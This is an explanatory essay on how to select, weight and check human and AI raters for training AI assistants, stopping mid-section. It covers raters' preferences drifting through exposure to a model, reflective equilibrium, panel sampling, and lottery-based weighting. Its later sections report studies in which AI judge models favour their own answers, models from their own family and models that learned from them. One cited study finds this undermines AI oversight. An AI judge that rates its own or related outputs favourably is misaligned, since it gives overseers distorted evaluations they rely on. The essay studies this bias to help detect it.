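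The advice company would also have to decide whose idea of a good adviser to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the norms, and expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single ranking of all outcomes. Where people have not agreed, a developer could use norms that they would hypothetically accept. Different groups could also have different versions of an assistant if it does little harm to others. For example, the company could let users choose between frank and encouraging advice, though a user's family might object if the family's savings were at stake.

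Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training assistants on human judgements of ideal assistance, so using role norms still requires raters. If months of supportive answers have changed what raters mean by respecting a user's autonomy, they can apply the norm differently even though its wording stays the same.

### Reflective equilibrium

The company can use each of these standards to correct the others, following a method the philosopher John Rawls described in 1971. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, a person compares her judgements with general principles that might account for them. Where they conflict, she revises whichever seems less defensible. She reaches reflective equilibrium when her principles and judgements agree. Her judgements can be general too, and she can reconsider even her firmest convictions.

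Rawls starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are able and in a suitable state to judge well, and want to get the answer right. They should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the result. He also lets people discard judgements they made hesitantly. A rater at the end of a distressing shift would fail these conditions, and one whose pay depends on agreeing with colleagues might too.

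In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit her initial judgements and makes only small corrections. If the company's raters mostly choose supportive answers, a narrow equilibrium might consist of those choices and the principle "support a plan the user has thought through". That principle would describe the ratings but do little to test them.

Wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, also includes rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The company would have to consider a principle such as "make sure the user has faced the main risks", what is known about how encouragement affects people's decisions, and how its ratings arose.

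Norman Daniels, who developed the wide form of reflective equilibrium, added an independence constraint. A background theory should rest at least partly on judgements other than those that support the principle it is meant to test. Suppose the company defends supportive advice with a theory that encouragement helps people flourish, but its only evidence is that raters prefer encouraging answers. The theory then gives the principle no support beyond the ratings themselves. A study of how people fared after different kinds of advice could provide independent evidence.

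Rawls described a method for one person, but a company has many raters. The Encyclopedia discusses several ways to involve the public, one of which uses people's judgements about cases without asking them for theories. This suits raters, who may have firm views about the café answers but no general account of good advice. The people who revise the principles can still ignore raters' judgements they dislike, so the company would need to give a reason for each judgement it sets aside.

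### Objections to reflective equilibrium

Critics argue that the method may only make prejudices more consistent. Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief credible, so a consistent set of such beliefs could still be fiction. Defenders reply that wide reflection tests beliefs against rival principles and outside evidence, which can overturn them. They concede that someone who starts with unreasonable enough convictions may keep them, much as a scientist committed to creationism may reach bad conclusions while appearing to follow scientific procedure.

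The reply is reasonable, but it depends on outside evidence. If everyone at the advice company already equates warmth with helpfulness, they may interpret each new argument to fit that belief. They can use a background theory to correct the belief only if someone is willing to take the theory's conflict with their judgements seriously.

Careful people can also reach different equilibria, as can one person at different times. Rawls accepted this possibility. Thomas Scanlon recommends going back to the point where two lines of reasoning separated and asking whether either side made a mistake. If neither did, both positions may be justified. Supporters of the method regard this as pluralism and deny that it makes justification merely relative to each person.

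When raters reach two different equilibria, a company that must release an assistant can openly choose one, offer more than one version, or limit the assistant to advice that both allow. Change over time is harder to handle, because a rater who has reconsidered her principles and one who has adapted to the policy may both reach a new, coherent position. The company needs a record of the reasons for each revision to have any chance of telling the two raters apart.

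A third objection concerns the choice of considered judgements. The Encyclopedia describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of moral problems influenced professional philosophers' judgements. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced the effect. Peter Singer has also argued that some moral intuitions are emotional responses that evolved in conditions that no longer exist. Defenders say that people can add such findings to their background theories and revise their judgements. Singer considers a method that can absorb every criticism in this way "close to vacuous". Scanlon answers that the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified, or ignoring one, before reflection begins.

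Bias in this selection is a particular danger with raters. A long-serving rater may be calm, well informed and confident that the supportive answer is better, because she has read thousands like it, while a newcomer may hesitate. If the company discards hesitant judgements, it may keep those that exposure has influenced most. Some philosophers reject the confidence requirement on the related ground that uncertain judgements may find support later in the process. The company would do better to record raters' confidence and keep the hesitant judgements in the comparison.

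### Brophy's case for language models

In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that developers of language models already follow a process similar to wide reflective equilibrium without fully recognising it. A model's initial training text resembles a mass of unexamined moral opinions. Human ratings and carefully chosen examples correspond to considered judgements, and the model's learned tendencies correspond to principles. Repeated training and adversarial testing expose conflicts, which developers then try to resolve.

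Brophy pays most attention to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles. He objects that developers may treat these principles as fixed. In wide reflective equilibrium, principles and judgements about difficult cases should each be open to revision in light of the other. If the café example showed that "respect the user's decision" led the assistant to hide serious risks, the advice company should reconsider the principle as well as the answer.

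Brophy also argues that matching human judgements is not enough to justify a model's behaviour, since a model can match them in ordinary tests and still fail under pressure. A process that looks for errors, considers rival theories and allows every element to change would provide further justification. He offers a conceptual argument and proposals for future methods, but no experimental evidence that models trained this way behave better.

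The comparison has weak points. Brophy counts rater comparisons as considered judgements, but raters often make them quickly and under conditions that Rawls would exclude. He also treats written constitutions as principles in one part of his account and as background theories in another. This matters under the independence constraint, because a constitution cannot independently support its own principles. Brophy acknowledges that language models lack beliefs and moral agency in the human sense, so their designers must do the reflecting. He adds that companies may care more about safe behaviour than about justifying the values behind it.

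Brophy's proposal is compatible with role-based norms, since a company could use reflective equilibrium to revise its idea of a good adviser. But the two approaches could conflict if a small team developed coherent norms that users reject, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not accept those norms just for being coherent. Brophy recommends including diverse groups in the process, which would reduce this risk.

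### Testing whether a change is legitimate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones, but the company can use three tests to gather evidence about a particular change.

One test is whether a rater would accept the change in her preferences if she knew its cause. The company can show her some of her early and recent choices, tell her what changed in between, such as new instructions or a large increase in supportive answers, and ask whether she stands by specific ratings. If she says she had stopped noticing when answers left out risks, the company has good reason to distrust those ratings.

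A rater may pass this test because training has also changed how she reflects, or because she wants to appear consistent. She may also fail it by abandoning a sound judgement after hearing an unflattering explanation of it. The result also depends on whether the company has correctly identified what changed her preferences, and a company that wants to keep the change may describe the cause too favourably.

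Training may have changed a rater's preferences by giving her reasons. For example, she may favour the supportive answer because she has learned that users who have planned carefully need help with the next step. If so, she should choose supportive answers less often when the user has not planned. The company can vary that detail and see whether her choices change with it. This gives better evidence than her explanation alone, because people can invent reasons after deciding.

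A reason that guides her choices may still be a bad one, particularly if she learned it from the assistant's persuasive answers. The test can also reject legitimate changes that did not begin with an argument. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of practising an art form to appreciate it better. Similarly, a rater may learn through experience to recognise tactful advice before she can explain what makes it tactful.

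**Does the change persist in a different setting?** The company can ask raters to judge similar answers after several weeks away from the assistant, in a different format, or for a purpose other than training. If their preference for supportive answers disappears, it may have depended on the rating task.

Some legitimate preferences depend on the setting, however, such as wanting more caution from an assistant than from a friend. A preference can also persist merely as a habit, and Treiman and colleagues explain their participants' later choices this way. Researchers who have measured lasting changes in people's moral choices also have to work out whether those changes are merely habits.

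The tests fail for different reasons, so the company can learn more by using them together. Suppose a rater rejects her preference for the supportive answer when she learns what caused it, her stated reason does not predict her choices, and the preference fades after a month away. The company then has good reason to give those ratings less weight. If the preference passes every test, the case for keeping it is stronger. But if training has thoroughly changed a rater's outlook, she could also pass, with plausible reasons and stable choices. The company therefore still needs judgements from people whom training has not changed in the same way.

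## Selecting and weighting a panel of human raters

The advice company will have to recruit beyond its current raters to find people whom training has not changed in the same way. It should first decide what it wants their judgements for, because that affects whom it recruits, how many people rate each comparison, what the raters see and how the company combines their answers.

### What the judgements are for

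In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers seldom say what role their raters play, and describes three roles, including extension and evidence. Under extension, raters apply the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to decide. The developer can overrule any rating it disagrees with, because the aim is to reproduce its view. Under evidence, raters tell the developer something it does not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or the opinion of a community, such as whether people find a phrase offensive.

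If a panel of raters has authority, the developer has reason to follow the panel's decision even when the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such a panel to a "mini-legislature". Its authority comes from being a random or representative sample of the public, and probably also from the developer's consent.

The table applies these roles to the café answers. It splits evidence in two, because facts and opinions call for different raters.

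| Role | Whom to recruit | A suitable question | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the company would | Which answer best fits our policy on advice? | Compare them with the company's own ratings | Majority vote |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is the advice about leases correct? | Measure agreement between raters | Usually majority vote |
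| Evidence of opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Would most users find this answer respectful? | Expect disagreement, and don't test against the company's own ratings | Keep the share who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant give this answer? | As for evidence of opinion | Depends on what is fair; majority vote is a common starting point |

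The choice of role depends mainly on what could make a rating right. The company needs evidence of the fact if a fact settles the question, and evidence of opinion if a community's standards settle it. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing independent settles the matter, Coyne thinks extension or authority can be appropriate. A developer's legitimate interest in its product's style favours extension, while a large effect on the public favours authority. Extension also makes clear that the developer is responsible for the result.

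The question "Which answer is more helpful?" combines several of these questions. Coyne recommends splitting such judgements into parts and collecting separate ratings for each. The advice company could ask people who know small businesses whether the closure figures are right, a sample of users whether the cautious answer sounds cold, and a representative panel how far an assistant should challenge a considered plan. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each part counts.

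Mixing roles can defeat the purpose of a panel. OpenAI selected raters for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, by how often they agreed with its researchers, with 75 per cent as a soft threshold. This makes sense under extension, but in a panel meant to represent public opinion it would remove the people whose views the developer most needs to hear. Coyne warns that a developer can appear to hand responsibility to the public or to experts while keeping control itself. But a panel can combine evidence and authority, as a jury does. People respect juries both for finding the truth and for how their members are chosen.

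Coyne does not discuss raters whom the model has changed, but exposure to the model would cause problems in every role raters play. It can make them less accurate about facts and less typical of the public. It also weakens their authority, because the company would be treating its own product's influence as a public mandate. The raters differ from voters, whose votes count even if advertising shaped them, because voters usually hear from more than one side, while the company's raters mostly read the outputs of one policy.

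### Whom to recruit

If the company wants evidence of opinion, it matters which groups are on the panel. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761, all written in response to prompts about gender. An average of 3.1 people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in about 85 per cent of cases.

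Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. In a regression that included country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, men rated answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 per cent more than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 rated the answers about 41 per cent less helpful than the youngest group did.

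The researchers then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same, with the former scoring higher. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

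For emotional awareness, the groups that gave higher ratings produced the lower-scoring models, probably because training changes a model less when raters already find its answers emotionally aware. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, an AI model that agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. A judge that shared the Black participants' standard might have ranked the models differently.

People within a group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Within the groups, alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. The advice company therefore can't rely on one or two people to represent each group.

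Recruiting a balanced panel is also difficult. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They asked a vendor to recruit raters who matched each country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education. In India, 69 per cent of the raters were men. Many raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. A second wave of recruitment targeted groups that were scarce in the first.

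The researchers selected 2,215 raters, roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance education. All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to check their written explanations. Even in the balanced American group, about three-quarters had completed a post-secondary qualification. The advice company might learn little from such a panel about how someone with less schooling would take a warning about leases.

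### How many people should rate each comparison

Adding raters helps most when their errors are independent. If each rater has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a fact, the majority in a panel of three is right 78 per cent of the time, and in a panel of eleven, 92 per cent. This reasoning underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites to support majority voting on facts. If a shared bias leaves each rater with a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a panel of three is right 35 per cent of the time, and in a panel of eleven, 25 per cent.

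Raters' errors are often correlated, for instance because they trained together or misread the same guideline. If each rating has variance σ² and any two raters' errors on a comparison have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average of n ratings is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Independent ratings would give σ²/n, so the correlated ratings are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. With 50 raters and a correlation of 0.1, it is 50 / 5.9, or about 8.5. If opinion on the café answers is evenly split, the standard error of the measured win rate is then about 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 independent raters.

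Adding people from the same pool soon stops helping. With 500 raters the effective sample size is 9.8, and it cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. Recruiting from separate pools works better. If the 50 raters come from five groups of ten, and errors are correlated only within each group, the effective sample size is about 26. The company could use several vendors, train the groups separately and keep raters from discussing live comparisons.

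The formula covers only errors that vary from one comparison to the next. If raters share a bias that pushes every comparison in the same direction, adding more raters won't remove it. The company may not detect such a bias from ρ either, because a constant bias shifts the average without making raters' errors vary together.

With a fixed budget, the company also has to choose between more raters per comparison and more comparisons. It needs many different comparisons to fit a preference model, and most of these can have only a few raters, but it needs many raters on the same comparisons to see how opinion divides. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Even ten independent raters leave a standard error of about 16 percentage points on an evenly split comparison, which is too large to tell whether the true share preferring one response is 50 or 60 per cent.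 Distinguishing the two would take roughly 100 independent raters, or pooling results from many similar comparisons.

### What to show the raters

A panel can only express a preference between the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models produce answers varied enough for people to express their preferences. They surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries, using nationally representative samples and everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips. For each prompt, people chose among four answers, three of which the researchers selected to express different values. Much of the analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values with secular and rational ones, and the other contrasts concern for economic and physical security with self-expression.

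Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and in English nearly all the answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values. The models' range covered only 41 per cent of the American participants' positions. Four answers sampled in the usual way from the same prompt included at least one traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time, and one that stressed security 30 per cent of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably make the values in their answers more varied.

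A simple change to the instructions helped. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The sets then included a traditional answer 60 per cent of the time and a security-minded one 53 per cent.

They next tested whether a model could learn a given value from comparisons between such answers. They used prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, and had an AI judge pick the answer closer to that value. After fine-tuning on ordinary candidate answers, models beat their original versions on the value in 43 to 68 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method and value. With the more varied answers, the range was 55 to 96 per cent. Varied answers from one model generally worked better than ordinary answers from 21 models. The exception was a small model that learned security values only from examples in its prompt.

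The same AI judge chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so these experiments show what a model can learn from a set of comparisons, but not what people prefer. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested the method on only two dimensions of value.

The advice company has this problem in its second round, when most pairs contain two supportive answers. It could ask for four answers that differ in how far they challenge the user: one that helps her start, one that advises waiting, one that explains what she would give up with each choice, and one that asks what would change her mind. It should check that the answers are equally accurate and well written, because a policy trained to be supportive may write poor cautious answers, which raters would then reject for their quality.

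### How to combine their answers

Majority voting increases the score differences that a preference model learns. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the supportive answer in each of many similar pairs. If the company trains on every rating, the model learns a score difference of 0.41. If it trains only on the majority vote of three independent raters, the supportive answer wins 65 per cent of the time and the difference grows to 0.61. With eleven raters, the figures are 75 per cent and 1.12. This is useful for questions of fact, but for questions of opinion it turns a modest majority into a strong preference.

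Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement when training models to be less toxic. Larger reductions are better.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Use every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Use only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

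Using every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than majority voting did, and the researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since using every rating gives about three times as many examples as using one per answer. The paper's main text describes no control for the amount of data. But averaging the ratings also gives one per answer and did almost as well as using every rating, so the amount of data probably isn't the whole explanation. Requiring full agreement would discard most of the answers.

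They also found that ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a binary one. All the participants had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged its categories afterwards, so the experiment measured the effect of discarding detail, not how people rate when given fewer options. The binary version also left out neutral ratings, so it had less data. A developer that already collects graded preferences could reasonably keep the grades rather than reduce them to a binary choice.

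The preference model's single score hides disagreement among raters even if the advice company keeps every rating, so the company should record each group's choices alongside the average.

### Choosing and weighting raters by lottery

If a panel is unbalanced, the company can select a balanced subset of it or give some raters more weight. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested both in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows from sortition, the use of lotteries to choose members of citizens' assemblies.

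The researchers set quotas for the panel, such as the share of members in each age group. The LEXIMIN algorithm then designs a lottery over panels that meet the quotas. It makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. People with the same characteristics get the same chance.

The Hard Panel version draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel version uses everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by their chance of selection. Both average the loss within each rater first, so someone who made many comparisons doesn't count for more. If Lᵢ is rater i's average loss, πᵢ is their chance of selection and k is the panel size, then a Hard Panel's expected loss is

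(1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ,

with the sum taken over all raters. This is also the Soft Panel's loss, so Soft Panel training amounts to using the average of all the panels the lottery could draw.

Suppose the advice company has 80 raters under 35 and 20 older ones, and wants a panel of 20 with ten from each group. Each younger rater has a 12.5 per cent chance of selection and each older rater a 50 per cent chance, so an older rater gets four times the weight of a younger one. If 70 per cent of the younger raters and 50 per cent of the older ones choose the supportive answer, weighting lowers its win rate from 66 to 60 per cent and the score difference from 0.66 to 0.41.

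Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people, which reduces the effective size of the panel. A standard survey formula estimates that size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the 100 weighted raters are equivalent to 64 equally weighted ones, even before the company allows for correlated errors.

Sana and colleagues drew a Hard Panel of 145 people from 1,394 PRISM raters, using quotas for seven characteristics, including religion and employment, to match American adults. For comparison, they also trained on all the raters without weights, and on PRISM's existing American sample of 230 people. The main experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters.

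The researchers evaluated the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped write in an earlier project. They generated 40 questions for each principle, and GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on everyone in 61.8 per cent of comparisons and the model trained on the ready-made sample in 57.6 per cent. The Soft Panel model beat the model trained on everyone in only 52 per cent. The ranking was the same for two smaller models.

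The Hard Panel's success is difficult to interpret because the researchers drew only one panel. Its loss equals the Soft Panel's only on average across draws, so this panel may have been unusually good for the test. The confidence intervals reflect variation in GPT-5.2's rankings, not variation between panels. Training on a smaller dataset also changed the model more, although the ranking held when the researchers adjusted for this. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as being in the United States.

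### What demographic balance cannot fix

Sana and colleagues acknowledge that quotas are an imperfect guide to people's values. Quotas also do nothing about exposure if every group has had the same amount. Suppose a share p_g of group g would have chosen the supportive answer before exposure, and exposure raises that share by δ in every group. If the company gives the groups weights w_g that add up to one, the result is

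Σ w_g(p_g + δ) = Σ w_g p_g + δ.

Reweighting the panel changes how much each group's original preferences count, but it can't remove a shift that exposure has caused in every group. Suppose 60 per cent of younger raters and 40 per cent of older ones originally chose the supportive answer, and exposure raised both figures by 15 points. With equal weights, the panel's average would rise from 50 to 65 per cent, and any other weights would leave the same 15-point shift. If exposure instead moved the younger group by 20 points and the older group by 10, giving the older group more weight would reduce the shift, but even counting only older raters would leave 10 points.

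The company could instead treat exposure as another characteristic and reserve half the places for people who have not worked on the assistant. If exposure had added 15 points, a mixed panel's result would still include about 7.5 of them. Keeping the two groups separate and comparing them is more useful, because the difference gives the company some idea of how large the shift is.

### Separating a reference panel from training

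The advice company could organise its raters in three groups.

| Group | What its members read | What the company uses their ratings for |
|---|---|---|
| Working panel of 120 | The current policy's outputs, every week | Fitting the preference model |
| Rotating intake of 20 each round | A fixed test before any training work, then the same outputs as the working panel | The test measures their starting judgements; later ratings help fit the model |
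| Reference panel of 50 | The current policy's outputs only during a test | Checking the other groups and the preference model |

If each intake of 20 raters joins the working panel and leaves after six rounds, the panel stays at 120 and nobody's exposure builds up indefinitely. The new raters' first test also lets the company compare them with experienced raters. The company should give this test before the new raters see worked examples, since those may come from earlier high-scoring answers.

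The reference panel has to see some of the current policy's answers to judge them. The company can mix these with answers from older policies and from human advisers, without labelling their sources. It should also limit how many sessions each person attends, because every session exposes them to the current policy's answers. Replacing members after three sessions would keep exposure low and still let the company see whether the same people's judgements change.

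Both panels should sometimes rate the same pairs under the same instructions. If the working panel then chooses the supportive answer 70 per cent of the time and the reference panel 55 per cent, different instructions cannot explain the gap. Experience still might explain it, because reference raters have had less practice at judging advice. The company could teach them the facts about leases and small businesses without using any of the model's answers.

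A reference panel costs money without adding to the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that their vendor paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At those rates, two hours from each of 50 reference raters would cost $2,800 to $9,000 a round in pay. Recruitment and support would add to this, especially for people who find the software difficult. The rotating intake also means that the company keeps losing raters just as they become skilled.

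### How separation can fail

Members of the reference panel may use AI assistants at home. Recruiting people who don't use the company's own assistant might not help much, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards similar values. Excluding everyone who uses any assistant would leave an unusual group that might not resemble the company's users. The company could instead ask panel members how much they use assistants and compare heavy users with light ones.

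Raters may also use AI tools to do the rating. Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 raters who failed quality or performance checks, and one ground for removal was suspected use of AI to write responses. If a reference rater pastes the café answers into an assistant and copies its choice, the company records the assistant's preference as a person's. If many raters use the same assistant, their errors also become correlated. An AI judge can be a useful check, but the company has to know that it is using one.

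Ordinary quality checks may not catch raters who use an AI assistant to answer for them. In the attention tests for Community Alignment, only one answer was relevant to the prompt, such as an essay listed with a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise. An assistant would pass easily, and it could also write a convincing explanation of its choice. Supervised sessions and unscheduled spoken questions about a rating would be harder to fake, but they cost more and may put some people off. Screening for consistency would not solve the problem either, because an assistant may be more consistent than a person.

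The company's staff can also undermine the separation between the reference raters and the working panel. If staff answer reference raters' questions in the working panel's chat room, both groups may learn the same view of good advice. If staff drop reference raters who often disagree with the working panel, the two groups will agree more because those raters are gone.

The panel also loses its independence if the company trains on its ratings or keeps adjusting the assistant until the panel approves. Even if the panel's members have not changed, the assistant would be fitted to their particular tastes. After using one reference panel's ratings to make a correction, the company should check the result with people who played no part in the correction.

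## Using AI models as raters

The advice company could use an AI model instead of people to compare answers. The model would cost far less than a panel and would never tire. But training produced its judgements too, and it may share training data with the assistant it rates or be built from the same earlier model.

### From a written principle to a label

Developers call a model that rates other models' outputs a judge. The company would give the judge a principle, such as "choose the answer that better helps the user decide for herself", followed by the user's message, the two answers and the labels A and B. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a number, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the company allows only the two labels, the formula in Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, becomes

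P(A) = e^(z_A/T) / (e^(z_A/T) + e^(z_B/T)) = sigmoid((z_A − z_B)/T),

where z_A and z_B are the logits and T is the temperature, a setting that brings the probabilities closer together when it is high. With T = 1, this has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, so the company can fit a preference model to the probabilities directly. Recording only the likelier label would exaggerate weak preferences, as majority voting does with human raters.

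*Claude's new constitution*, published by Anthropic, explains that its Claude models use a written constitution to rank possible responses, and that the rankings can help train later versions of Claude.

The principle still leaves a lot open to interpretation. Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the wording of a prompt or the model used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points in tasks typical of business research. Unlike a human rater, who had views about advice before the company hired her, an AI judge interprets "helps the user decide" according to what it learned in training, possibly from the same kind of ratings the company now distrusts.

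### Preference for its own answers

If the company uses its assistant to rate the assistant's own answers, the ratings may reflect self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues measured this in eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026). Each model answered 620 clinical questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer, so differences in quality between answers could not explain the result.

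All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Qwen models rarely put their own answers first, so counting only first places would have missed their bias.

The size of the gap is a poor guide to which judge is most biased. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97, but the published figures imply that the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could hardly have ranked them more than one place higher.

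Hiding names does little to prevent self-preference. When the researchers revealed who wrote each answer, the average gap fell by only 0.09 places, so the judges must be responding mainly to something in the text, such as its style. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a stronger bias when judges recognised text as their own. Familiarity did not fully explain the bias, because some remained among the texts each judge found most predictable.

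Ansari and colleagues' study shows that judges are unusually generous to their own answers. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show whether the other judges ranked them correctly.

### Preference for related models

The company could use a different model from the same family as its assistant, but this might not remove the bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 judgements from four older families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No model judged its own answers, but each judge still supported its family's answers more than the other three judges did, by an average of 6.7 percentage points.

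This comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Measured this way, the Qwen and Yi judges are each biased by 7.6 points toward their own family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would largely measure whose answers were better. By that measure, the Qwen judge appears biased by 16 points and the Yi judge unbiased, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

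A judge can also favour a model that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had different models write answers to 30,000 prompts and trained copies of a smaller model (the students) on each set. The models that wrote the answers then judged the students. The leakage score is how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of that judge's and a second judge's win rates for the same student, as a percentage of the average. If a judge gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent and the second judge gives that student 40 per cent, the score is 20 per cent.

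The table shows results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged over two tests.

| Link between the judge and the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
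| The judge only chose between answers, and the student learned from its choices | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to using an AI rater, and suggests that a student picks up less of a model's style by copying its preferences than by copying its answers. The bias also varied between models, and almost disappeared in the comparison between students of GPT-4o and students of Llama 3.3. All these models date from 2024, so the exact scores may not apply to current ones.

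The judges' accuracy at recognising their students' answers was close to guessing, but a text classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student 82 per cent of the time. The company therefore can't rule out leakage by asking a judge whether it recognises an answer.

AI judges can favour models similar to themselves even without a family connection. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

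### The order of the answers

Some AI judges tend to choose whichever answer comes first. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders, and the judge picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4 per cent of cases. Gemma did so in 78.8 per cent.

Random error alone could not produce so many reversals. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of the order, its two choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 per cent. If it instead ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, it names different winners with probability q² + (1 − q)². A q of about 0.88 would explain Gemma's result.

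Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge's choice reversed when the order was swapped. This cancels the effect of order but can also hide a real preference. When they looked only at pairs with consistent choices, the same-family advantage rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points, though some judges contributed far more of those pairs than others.

The company could average the judge's probabilities instead. If the supportive answer gets 90 per cent when it comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second, the average is 60 per cent, which keeps a preference that would be lost if the result were recorded as a tie.

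### Why AI raters agree so often

Agreement between AI raters can be mistaken for reliability. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had two people rate each of 720 comparisons. On graded preferences, the human raters had a weighted kappa of 0.43 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while most pairs of AI models scored above 0.8.

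The difference may be smaller with other models or methods. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers inferred their preferences from which answer was more predictable to each model. Some pairs consisted of the same model before and after tuning, and the tuned models agreed more with their earlier versions than with people. An earlier version of the company's judge may therefore not provide independent ratings.

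Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. On this and two similar tests, Kohli roughly estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

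All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Using one judge from each family did not help, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. A test with pairwise preferences also produced about two effective votes.

### When a model endorses its own principles

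A developer may want to ask a model whether it agrees with the principles it applies. Claude is a useful example because Anthropic trains it on *Claude’s constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith credit several Claude models with contributing to the text.

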